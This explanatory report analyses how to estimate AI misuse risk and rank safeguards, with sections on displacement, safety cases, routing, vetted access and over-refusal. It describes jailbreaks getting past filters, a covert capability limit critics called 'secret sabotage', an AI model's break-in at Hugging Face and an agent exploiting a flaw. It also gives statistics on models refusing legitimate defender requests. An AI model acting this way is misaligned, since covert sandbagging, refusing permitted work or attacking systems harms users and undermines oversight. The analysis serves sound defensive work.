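A filter that lets some attempts through can still prevent serious harm, because one answer is rarely enough to cause it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who needs 30 answers would have to make 600 attempts on average and could be banned at any point. But if somebody finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any request, the same attacker would need only about 30 attempts.

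Real attacks also differ from the prompts in a test. Suppose 90% of misusers are casual and 10% are determined, and the filter stops 95% of the casual ones but only 30% of the determined ones. The filter stops 88.5% of misusers overall, but if the determined ones cause 80% of the harm, it prevents only 43% of the harm.

Developers combine safeguards to make up for the weakness of each one, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, only 1% of those requests get past both. But if half the requests that fool the first filter also fool the second, perhaps because the developer trained both on the same examples, 5% get past both. A developer should therefore test the whole system instead of multiplying the layers' miss rates. Layers of different kinds are less likely to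 share a weakness. An identity check, for instance, doesn't depend on how someone words a request.

### Displacement

Displacement reduces the harm a safeguard prevents, even when nobody gets past it. Suppose a safeguard stops 60% of misusers, and 70% of those switch to an equally useful open-weight model. Only the other 30% of those stopped give up, so the safeguard prevents 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of the harm.

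If the substitute is less useful, the safeguard prevents more:

*share of harm prevented = s × (1 − d × q)*

Here *s* is the share of misusers stopped, *d* is the share of stopped misusers who switch to a substitute, and *q* is the harm they add with the substitute as a fraction of the harm they would add with the original model. If the open-weight model is half as useful, *q* is 0.5 and the safeguard prevents 39% of the harm. The formula assumes that all misusers would do equal harm without the safeguard.

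An analyst has to be careful not to count displacement twice. Suppose people who misuse a model would cause $10 million more harm a year than there would be in a world without AI. If 70% of them would use the open-weight model if this model didn't exist, $7 million of that harm would happen anyway.

| | Baseline: no AI | Baseline: other models available |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk before the safeguard | $10 million | $3 million |
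| Harm the safeguard prevents | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Share of marginal risk removed | 18% | 60% |
| Residual risk | $8.2 million | $1.2 million |

The safeguard prevents $1.8 million of harm under either baseline. But an analyst who applied the 18% to the $3 million would credit it with only $540,000, which subtracts the people who would switch twice, since the $3 million already excludes them. Displacement is also why some companies' policies allow weaker safeguards when rivals lack them, but in this example the safeguard still prevents $1.8 million of harm even though most people evade it by switching.

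How much misuse a safeguard shifts to other models depends on which ones are available. Blocked misusers may not even need an open-weight model, because some leading models' safeguards held up much worse than others' in independent testing that FAR.AI published in July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on one of AISI's practice networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

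A safeguard is less valuable when open-weight models catch up sooner. Suppose no blocked misusers switch models until an open-weight model catches up, and 70% switch once it does. If catching up takes ten months, the safeguard in the example would prevent 53% of the harm during the safeguarded model's first year. If it takes four months, the safeguard would prevent 32%.

The gap may also widen again. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. That July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the most recent closed models on cyber tasks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 fully completed none of 41 difficult tasks involving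 browser software, while the strongest comparison models completed 20 on average. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's parameters. Misusers blocked by a closed model's safeguards may therefore still have no equally capable model to download for the most advanced kinds of attack.

### OpenAI's comparison of open-weight models

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the most harm outsiders could do with it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They retrained the model to stop refusing, then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

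Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. It was generally the best of the open-weight models at biology, but on most tests another open-weight model already came close to the released version. They concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models", and this helped OpenAI decide to release it.

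The researchers didn't retrain the competing models or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst-case capabilities, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss look too high. But their baseline was other recent open-weight models, so the result doesn't show how much risk such models had collectively added.

The comparison is now out of date. GLM-5.2 does about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as the best closed models of February 2026, while the retrained gpt-oss could not match o3, from early 2025. Criminals can now download models that are better at hacking, so gpt-oss probably adds less cyber risk than it did. But a developer can't use the 2025 result to justify releasing a new open-weight model, because the new model would have to be compared with today's models. AISI's results cover only cyber, so they don't show whether the biology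 half of OpenAI's conclusion still holds.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring safety cases and ways to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a safety case for a hypothetical developer. They measure how much extra time a misuser would need to get past the safeguards, rather than a catch rate.

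Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, paid according to its success, then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long each member takes. Banning the testers would interrupt the work, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have lost to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

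The experts also estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how much damage a success causes, how long people are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed in that time with and without the model. Safeguards reduce the chance of success because attackers spend part of their time evading them:

*chance of success after t + e months with safeguards = chance after t months without them*

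Here *e* is the extra time needed to obtain *t* months' worth of help. As an invented example, suppose 50 people a year make an attempt, each success causes $100 million of harm, and people must spend two extra months evading the safeguard for each month's worth of help they get from the model.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the model | With the model, no safeguards | With the model and safeguards |
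|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Expected annual harm | | $4 million | $36 million | $6 million |

With the safeguards, someone willing to spend three months gets only one month's worth of help, so their chance of success falls from 1.0% to 0.2%. The safeguards reduce the marginal risk from $32 million a year to a residual $2 million, removing about 94% of the added harm. If attackers could get help from other models, the analyst would include that help in the column without the model and account for people who switch to those models when the safeguards slow them down.

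The estimate holds only while the safeguards work, and a universal jailbreak could suddenly make them useless. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with illustrative figures and found that the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because attackers needed time to use the jailbreak. A developer that kept a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore have acted in time.

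In the invented example, losing the safeguards would eventually raise the expected harm by $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month. If this happened once a year and the developer took a month to respond, the residual risk would rise from $2 million to roughly $4.5 million. With a six-month response, it would rise to about $17 million. The residual risk figure therefore combines the model's added ability, the effort needed to defeat its safeguards and the speed of the response.

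Clymer and colleagues say some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. For instance, they assume a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although a well-known jailbreak might attract more people. Their case also covers only novices with less than $30,000, and it doesn't suit harms that someone could cause in a few days, before the developer could react.

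It is also difficult to say how confident to be in the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a different kind of case, which argues that a model isn't capable enough to help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, though trying to do so could help improve the argument.

This is difficult partly because a safety case needs many claims to be true at once. Murray and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining the claims often assume they are independent. Ten independent claims that each have a 95% chance of being true have a 60% chance of all being true. If the claims aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. In the case by Clymer and colleagues, several claims rely on expert assessment, so one mistaken group of experts could undermine several at once.

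### Expert forecasts with and without safeguards

Another approach is to ask experts how much a set of safeguards would reduce the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median experts' forecasts were:

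| Scenario | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

By these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the measures remove 0.85 of them, or 89%. That reduction can't be attributed to AI safeguards alone, because the last scenario combines protection against jailbreaks with legal requirements that the most advanced models stay closed and that companies selling synthetic DNA and similar material screen their customers and orders. Keeping the models closed would largely prevent displacement to new open-weight models, something no single developer can do.

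Screening would also stop some people who never use AI, so 0.3% would no longer be the right baseline. If screening lowered the risk without AI to 0.2%, AI would still be adding 0.2 points in the last scenario, twice as much as the table suggests.

The experts' other forecasts give some reason for caution. They expected the risk to reach 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most of them thought wouldn't happen until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. But in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate was still only 0.3%. The later group may have been less worried, or the test may have mattered less than the first group expected.

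Evidence from trials changed some forecasts. After learning that AI had not significantly helped novices in the Active Site trial, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

The forecasters disagreed far more than these medians show. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The residual risk of 0.1 points in the earlier survey is tiny compared with that spread, so the earlier survey is better evidence that experts expect the combined measures to help than of how much risk would remain.

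## Deciding which contexts get the safeguards

A developer that has estimated the marginal risk in several contexts, and how much of it each safeguard would remove, still has to choose where to act. The basic rule is to compare the harm each safeguard would prevent with its full cost, and to start with those that prevent the most harm per dollar.

### Three contexts, three rankings

*harm prevented per dollar = marginal risk × share removed ÷ full cost*

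The full cost of a safeguard is what the developer spends building and running it, plus the value of the legitimate work it blocks. For now, suppose the three safeguards in this invented example block no legitimate work. The shares removed already allow for displacement to other models.

| | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected annual harm | $5.1 million | $60 million | $500 million |
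| Marginal risk | $3.1 million | $40 million | $0.5 million |
| Annual cost of the safeguard | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Share of marginal risk removed | 60% | 5% | 80% |
| Harm prevented | $1.86 million | $2.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Harm prevented per dollar | $1.86 | $1.00 | $0.40 |

The developer should rank the contexts by harm prevented per dollar, which gives the order A, B, C. Ranking them by total harm would give C, B, A, and ranking them by marginal risk would give B, A, C.

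The AI system adds only a thousandth of the harm in context C, although C would get the most attention in a newspaper. Even a perfect safeguard there would prevent just $0.5 million of harm at a cost of $1 million, so the developer should not add one, however large its budget. Context B has nearly thirteen times A's marginal risk, but its safeguard hardly works and only breaks even. The developer might do better to look for a new one, since each extra percentage point of B's marginal risk removed would be worth $400,000 a year.

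Harm prevented per dollar can mislead when the choice is between two safeguards for the same context. Suppose a simpler safeguard for A costs $0.2 million and removes 20% of the marginal risk. It prevents $3.10 of harm per dollar, compared with $1.86 for the better safeguard. But upgrading to the better safeguard costs another $0.8 million and prevents another $1.24 million of harm, so the upgrade is also worthwhile. Adding a second safeguard on top of the better one brings diminishing returns. The marginal risk left in A is $1.24 million, so a second safeguard that cost $1 million and removed 60% of the remainder would prevent only $0.74 million of harm, less than its cost.

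Counting the legitimate work that safeguards block can reverse the ranking. Suppose people make a million legitimate requests a year in context A, the safeguard wrongly blocks 3% of them, and each block wastes half an hour of work worth $30. That adds $900,000 to the safeguard's cost. It then prevents $0.98 of harm per dollar of cost, which is slightly less than B's safeguard prevents and too little to cover its own cost.

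Sending the blocked requests to a weaker model may make the safeguard worthwhile. If each wrongly diverted user loses only $5, the added cost falls to $150,000. Misusers also get the weaker model's help, so suppose the safeguard removes 50% of the marginal risk instead of 60%. It would still prevent about $1.35 of harm per dollar.

### When more measurement is worth buying

These inputs are all estimates. Safeguarding B prevents more harm per dollar than safeguarding A if B's marginal risk exceeds about $74 million, or if its safeguard removes more than 9.3% of the risk instead of 5%. A small test could easily miss a difference of that size.

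More measurement is worthwhile only if a plausible result would change the decision. Suppose the developer's engineers have time to build only one of the two safeguards, and analysts see an 80% chance that B's marginal risk is $25 million and a 20% chance that it is $100 million. The average is still $40 million.

| | A's safeguard, after costs | B's safeguard, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| B's marginal risk is $25 million (80%) | $0.86 million | −$0.75 million |
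| B's marginal risk is $100 million (20%) | $0.86 million | $3.0 million |
| Average | $0.86 million | $0 |

Without further evidence, the developer should build A's safeguard. There is a 20% chance that B's safeguard is the better choice, in which case switching to it would gain $2.14 million. With a study that revealed B's true marginal risk, the developer would know whether to switch, so the study is worth up to 20% of $2.14 million, or about $430,000.

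Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one were right only 80% of the time, half of its "high" results would be false alarms, and it would be worth only about $85,000. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. A trial that expensive would not be worth running for this decision alone, though several developers could share the cost and use the result for several models.

A study of context C may be worth nothing even though the estimate of its marginal risk is poor. C's safeguard is worth its cost only if the marginal risk exceeds $1.25 million. If analysts are confident that the risk lies between $0.1 million and $1.0 million, neither narrowing that tenfold range nor improving the estimate of the $500 million total will change the developer's decision.

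### What "demonstrably high" should mean

If a developer reserves safeguards for contexts where the marginal risk is "demonstrably high", both words can mislead it. B's marginal risk is high, but its safeguard is harder to justify than the one for A, which is worthwhile even though A's marginal risk is much lower.

The word "demonstrably" is a bigger problem, because it requires proof without saying how much. If it means a statistically significant result, a developer would ignore many risks that are worth acting on. The Active Site trial, for example, found no significant effect, but its data could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. The requirement also gives developers a reason not to run trials, since a company that runs none will never demonstrate a risk.

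A better standard depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance that the risk is real, a safeguard is worth its cost when

*p > full cost ÷ harm prevented if the risk is real*

A's safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $1.86 million in harm if the risk is real, so the developer should want at least a 54% chance that it is. A $5 million safeguard that would halve a risk of $1 billion a year would prevent $500 million if the risk is real, so a 1% chance is enough to justify it, even though a risk that unlikely to be real is not demonstrably high.

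On its own, this formula would let anyone justify any safeguard by imagining a large enough disaster. The Frontier Model Forum limits the special rules for extreme risks to cases with a credible pathway to harm. It accepts that a credible risk can be unlikely, but warns developers against becoming too speculative. Someone who claims a 1% chance of harm should be able to describe the steps leading to it and explain why existing defences might not stop it.

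### Waiting for evidence or acting early

One reason to wait is that researchers and security staff lose time as soon as a safeguard starts blocking them, while the harm it is meant to prevent may be uncertain. Better evidence would also help the developer aim the safeguard more narrowly. Early estimates of harm can also be too high. In the Active Site trial, AI helped novices less than most experts had expected, so a safeguard based on their forecasts might have been too broad.

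Waiting for proof of harm before adding safeguards works badly when the harm would be extreme. The Frontier Model Forum singles out risks whose effects could be instantaneous or irreversible, because these may give developers too little warning to react. For example, the first clear proof that a model helps people build biological weapons could be an epidemic, and safeguards added then would be too late to prevent it.

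Many companies try to get the benefits of both approaches with "if-then" rules, which require stronger protections once a model reaches a set level of ability. The Forum argues that such rules prevent both premature spending and dangerous delay. But they work only if the protections are ready when a model reaches that level.

In his post for METR, Righetti distinguishes when developers should start building a safeguard from when it has to work reliably. He notes that recent filters for chemical and biological risks probably took teams of engineers months to develop. He wants tested safeguards to be available by the time a trial shows a need for them, and adds that early use gives developers time to reduce wrongful refusals.

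The two questions can have different answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a new ability is adding $10 million of harm a month, and a trial will determine within a year whether it is. A safeguard that would remove half the harm takes six months and $3 million to build, and would block $1 million of legitimate work a month.

If the developer starts building the safeguard only after the trial, people go unprotected for six extra months. Building it during the trial costs at most $3 million and prevents 6 × $5 million × 15%, or $4.5 million, of expected harm. But switching it on before the trial ends would block $1 million of legitimate work a month and prevent only $750,000 of expected harm. The developer should build the safeguard now and leave it off until the trial ends unless the chance that the risk is real rises above 20%.

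When misuse could be catastrophic, the expected harm in a single month could exceed the value of years of blocked work, so the developer should switch the safeguard on at once. Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic refined the filter. Compared with that delay, launching with a crude filter left biologists no worse off and gave everyone else the model sooner.

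### Restricted release and request routing

Anthropic, for example, narrowed the safeguards on its strongest models in stages in 2026. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the programme, Project Glasswing, had nearly 50 launch partners and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

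Restricting access this tightly keeps most attackers from using a model, but it also excludes people with harmless uses, such as working on a spreadsheet. Anthropic tried to solve this problem with Fable 5. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch, flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

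The routing seems to work as Anthropic intended. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because classifiers detect those tasks and route them to Opus 4.8. Routing therefore keeps the added cyber risk near the older model's level, but not at zero, because an attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give.

Within cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

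| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

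Anthropic separates the two middle categories by judging the marginal risk of each request. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models could find a flaw, Anthropic thinks Fable 5's help benefits defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic uses the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw today scores zero because every scanner detects it, though it would have been serious when the flaw became public. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but the baseline moves whenever another company releases a stronger model, so the scale is open to risk creep.

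Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

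By that account, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and admitted that it would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. This safeguard looks like the one for context C if it is judged only by the harm it prevents. But the government lifted the controls on June 30, and if the classifier helped persuade it to do so, the classifier helped users get the model back. A developer can reasonably count that as a benefit, as long as it doesn't report it as a reduction in risk.

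### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI relies more on finding out who is asking. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking fixes. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on live systems. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable.

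Vetting users can make a safeguard worthwhile even when blocking everyone would not be. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with a risky security task. One hundred are criminals who would each cause an additional $50,000 of expected harm with the model's help, and the other 9,900 would each get $1,000 of value from it. The developer can check identities for $80 a person, and 8,000 legitimate users and two criminals would pass.

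| | Block everyone | Block only people who haven't passed vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $5.0 million | $4.9 million |
| Legitimate work blocked | $9.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Cost of vetting | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Harm prevented per dollar | $0.51 | $1.81 |

The result depends on keeping criminals out of vetted accounts, and criminals can avoid the checks by stealing an account from someone who passed them. OpenAI therefore requires phishing-resistant logins for users at the more permissive levels. It also still blocks requests from defenders at the middle level for help with actions such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

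OpenAI kept this structure as its models improved. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers for the company's GPT-5.6 models. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives access to a version trained to refuse less.

When OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, it delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It offered advanced cyber work first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. It applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's general release on September 3.

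### Who gets blocked by mistake

The best data on wrongly blocked security work come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US contest in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

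The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as requests without such words.

Models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. These could have been different kinds of request, so Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation and tried again, and refusals fell to 13.7%. Any attacker could type the same claim, so there is some reason for a model not to rely on it. This is an argument for checking identity outside the conversation, as OpenAI does.

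The 12.2% probably overstates how often the students got nothing useful, because Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers as refusals. All three models date from 2024, so the figures can't be applied to current safeguards. Newer evidence is mostly benchmark results and companies' own reports.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing affected by its safeguards. Business customers using the model's API got no answer to a flagged request unless they had set up a fallback to another model. The loss was smaller with the fallback on. In a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on tasks that went to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

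How often the safeguards intervene depends heavily on which users are counted. Anthropic put the rate at under 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another version of the same article, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Neither average is a good guide to how often a virologist would trigger the safeguards. If security and biology professionals account for 5% of sessions and trigger the safeguards in 60% of them, while everyone else triggers them in 1%, the overall rate is still just under 4%. A developer should therefore measure blocked work separately for the groups most likely to need it.

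Anthropic has since reduced how often its safeguards interfere with ordinary use. In August it retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and teaching questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users of Fable 5.1 could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. This supports Righetti's view that developers can refine a safeguard through use. But Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, so improvements in a model's abilities can offset the reduction in interventions that a better classifier allows.

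Professional biologists have gained the least. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.2, still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. According to the article, Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, partly to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges in the subjects where it finds the fewest mistaken blocks, but users who are blocked by mistake in those subjects still pay.

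Users can at least complain about a block they can see. Fable 5 originally also had a hidden limit on certain AI research requests, which affected about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic changed this policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit may be harder for people misusing the model to get around, but legitimate users who get a poor answer without knowing why can't report the mistake, and may base further work on that answer.

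Security companies argue that blocking defenders does much more harm than average figures suggest. In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Cisco's security research group Talos complains that safeguards slow defenders while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Bianco points to the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud model refused to help, and switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the response.

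Cisco sells security products, and Bianco describes one incident without measuring how often such refusals happen. He also says that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, which fits poorly with AISI's finding that they were still four to seven months behind at cyberattacks. But he is right that the timing of a refusal matters. An hour lost during a break-in can cost far more than an hour lost in a training exercise, so a developer that values every blocked request at the same $30 will underestimate the cost to defenders. If security teams tracked how often models refuse them, as he suggests, developers would also get the data they need.

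### What a single ranking hides

The rule adds up harm and cost without regard to who bears them. In context A, the developer pays $1 million for the safeguard, and other people avoid $1.86 million of harm. A company that counted only its own losses would not build it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 272-expert survey, shows that this split is widespread. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable to harm, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing it. Other industries address this split with liability and mandatory standards, which are weak or absent for AI.

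Losing the same amount of money also hurts some victims more than others. Ranking safeguards by total dollars saved puts one that saves a bank $2 million above one that costs the same and saves 1,000 pensioners $1,500 each. A developer can account for this by listing the victims next to each figure, or by giving more weight to losses that people can't afford.

Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and violations of human rights are hard to express as clear estimates. Harms without an estimate may count as zero by default in a ranking by dollars. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. Rounding helps a little because it removes meaningless differences, such as $1.00 versus $0.98 per dollar, and keeps those that are probably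 meaningful, such as $1.86 versus $0.40.

Averages also don't show how extreme the worst outcomes could be. Suppose a fourth context has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $31 billion of added harm. Its marginal risk is $3.1 million, the same as A's. If its safeguard also cost $1 million and removed 60% of the risk, the two contexts would rank equally. But A's harm is minor and steady, while a $31 billion loss is on the scale that the Frontier Model Forum treats as potentially catastrophic.

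A developer can set a limit on the chance of catastrophe, pay for whatever safeguards are needed to stay below it, and use the ranking to decide how to spend the remaining money. The limit needs a safety margin because the estimated chance may be too low. For example, if the estimate is one in 10,000 but the true chance is three times as high, the risk exceeds a limit of one in 5,000. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out such margins, although the EU's Code of Practice requires them. They also found no agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, however well it scores on the others.

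Finally, a safeguard can push misuse into a context with less protection. The removal rates in the table account for people who switch to another model, but not for those who use the same model for a different crime. A criminal who can't get help with malware may turn to romance scams. If 30% of the harm that A's safeguard prevents reappears elsewhere, the safeguard prevents a net $1.30 million of harm instead of $1.86 million. If more than 46% reappears, the safeguard is no longer worth its cost.

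Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, cover fraud and scams only if they involve malware or some other cyber element, though separate classifiers handle some of the activities outside that scope. After adding a safeguard, a developer should check whether misuse has risen in neighbouring contexts and then recalculate the ranking, because B's marginal risk may no longer be $40 million once criminals have moved there from A.

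## Checking the estimates against recorded harm

A developer that ranks contexts by marginal risk relies on forecasts. Once people are using the model, the developer can compare those forecasts with what happened. The comparison is difficult because records of harm show how many people lost money or were hurt, but not how many of them would have avoided that harm without the AI system.

### Making a forecast that can fail

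The developer should write its forecast down before release, with a range, a baseline, a date and the data source it will be checked against. Many warnings about AI are too vague to check. On November 3, 2026, Martin reported a warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, that Britain could see an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. The warning may well be right, but nobody can score it without a number or a deadline. A forecast that reports to the NCSC would double between the first quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027 could be checked.

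The forecast also has to describe the model as people will use it. Anterola and colleagues estimated losses of $67.9 billion a year by assuming that anyone could use a model at the level of Mythos Preview. If safeguards keep most criminals out, losses below that figure don't refute the estimate. A developer that wants to check its estimates needs to forecast the residual risk as well as the risk without safeguards.

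The outcome should be something counted the same way before and after the release, such as insurance claims or payments that banks refund. A simple before-and-after comparison would still attribute every change to AI. Analysts can reduce that error by comparing people more exposed to the harm with people less exposed.

Suppose a new hacking tool works only on systems connected to the internet. An analyst counts successful attacks per 1,000 businesses in the six months before and after its release (the figures are invented):

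| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses with many systems online | 10 | 24 | +14, or 2.4 times |
| Businesses with few systems online | 5 | 8 | +3, or 1.6 times |

The second group gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the tool. If attacks on the first group would also have grown by a factor of 1.6, there would have been 16, so the tool caused 8 of the 24. If they would have risen by 3, there would have been 13, so the tool caused 11. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Data from several earlier periods can help show whether attacks on the two groups usually rise by the same ratio or the same amount.

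Either calculation is wrong if the tool also affects the businesses with few systems online. If it causes some of the attacks on them, the analyst will underestimate the tool's effect. If criminals abandon them for easier victims, the analyst will overestimate it.

Suppose the developer had forecast that the tool would increase attacks on the first group by 25%, with a 90% range from 10% to 40%. The increase was 50% by the first calculation and 85% by the second, so the forecast was too low either way. The developer then has to find out which factor it got wrong. If criminals made more attempts but succeeded no more often, the developer should revise its estimate of attempts.

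One outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% range, so one miss doesn't discredit a forecaster. But if the ranges were right, three or more misses in ten independent forecasts would happen only about 7% of the time.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 provides real data for checking the estimates. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems. The attackers used software originally designed for security testing, which tests all of a victim's online systems in quick succession.

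Johnson also quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and asked the agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) gives the figures for July to September, and subtracting these from the total of 2,094 leaves 514 for April to June.

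| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
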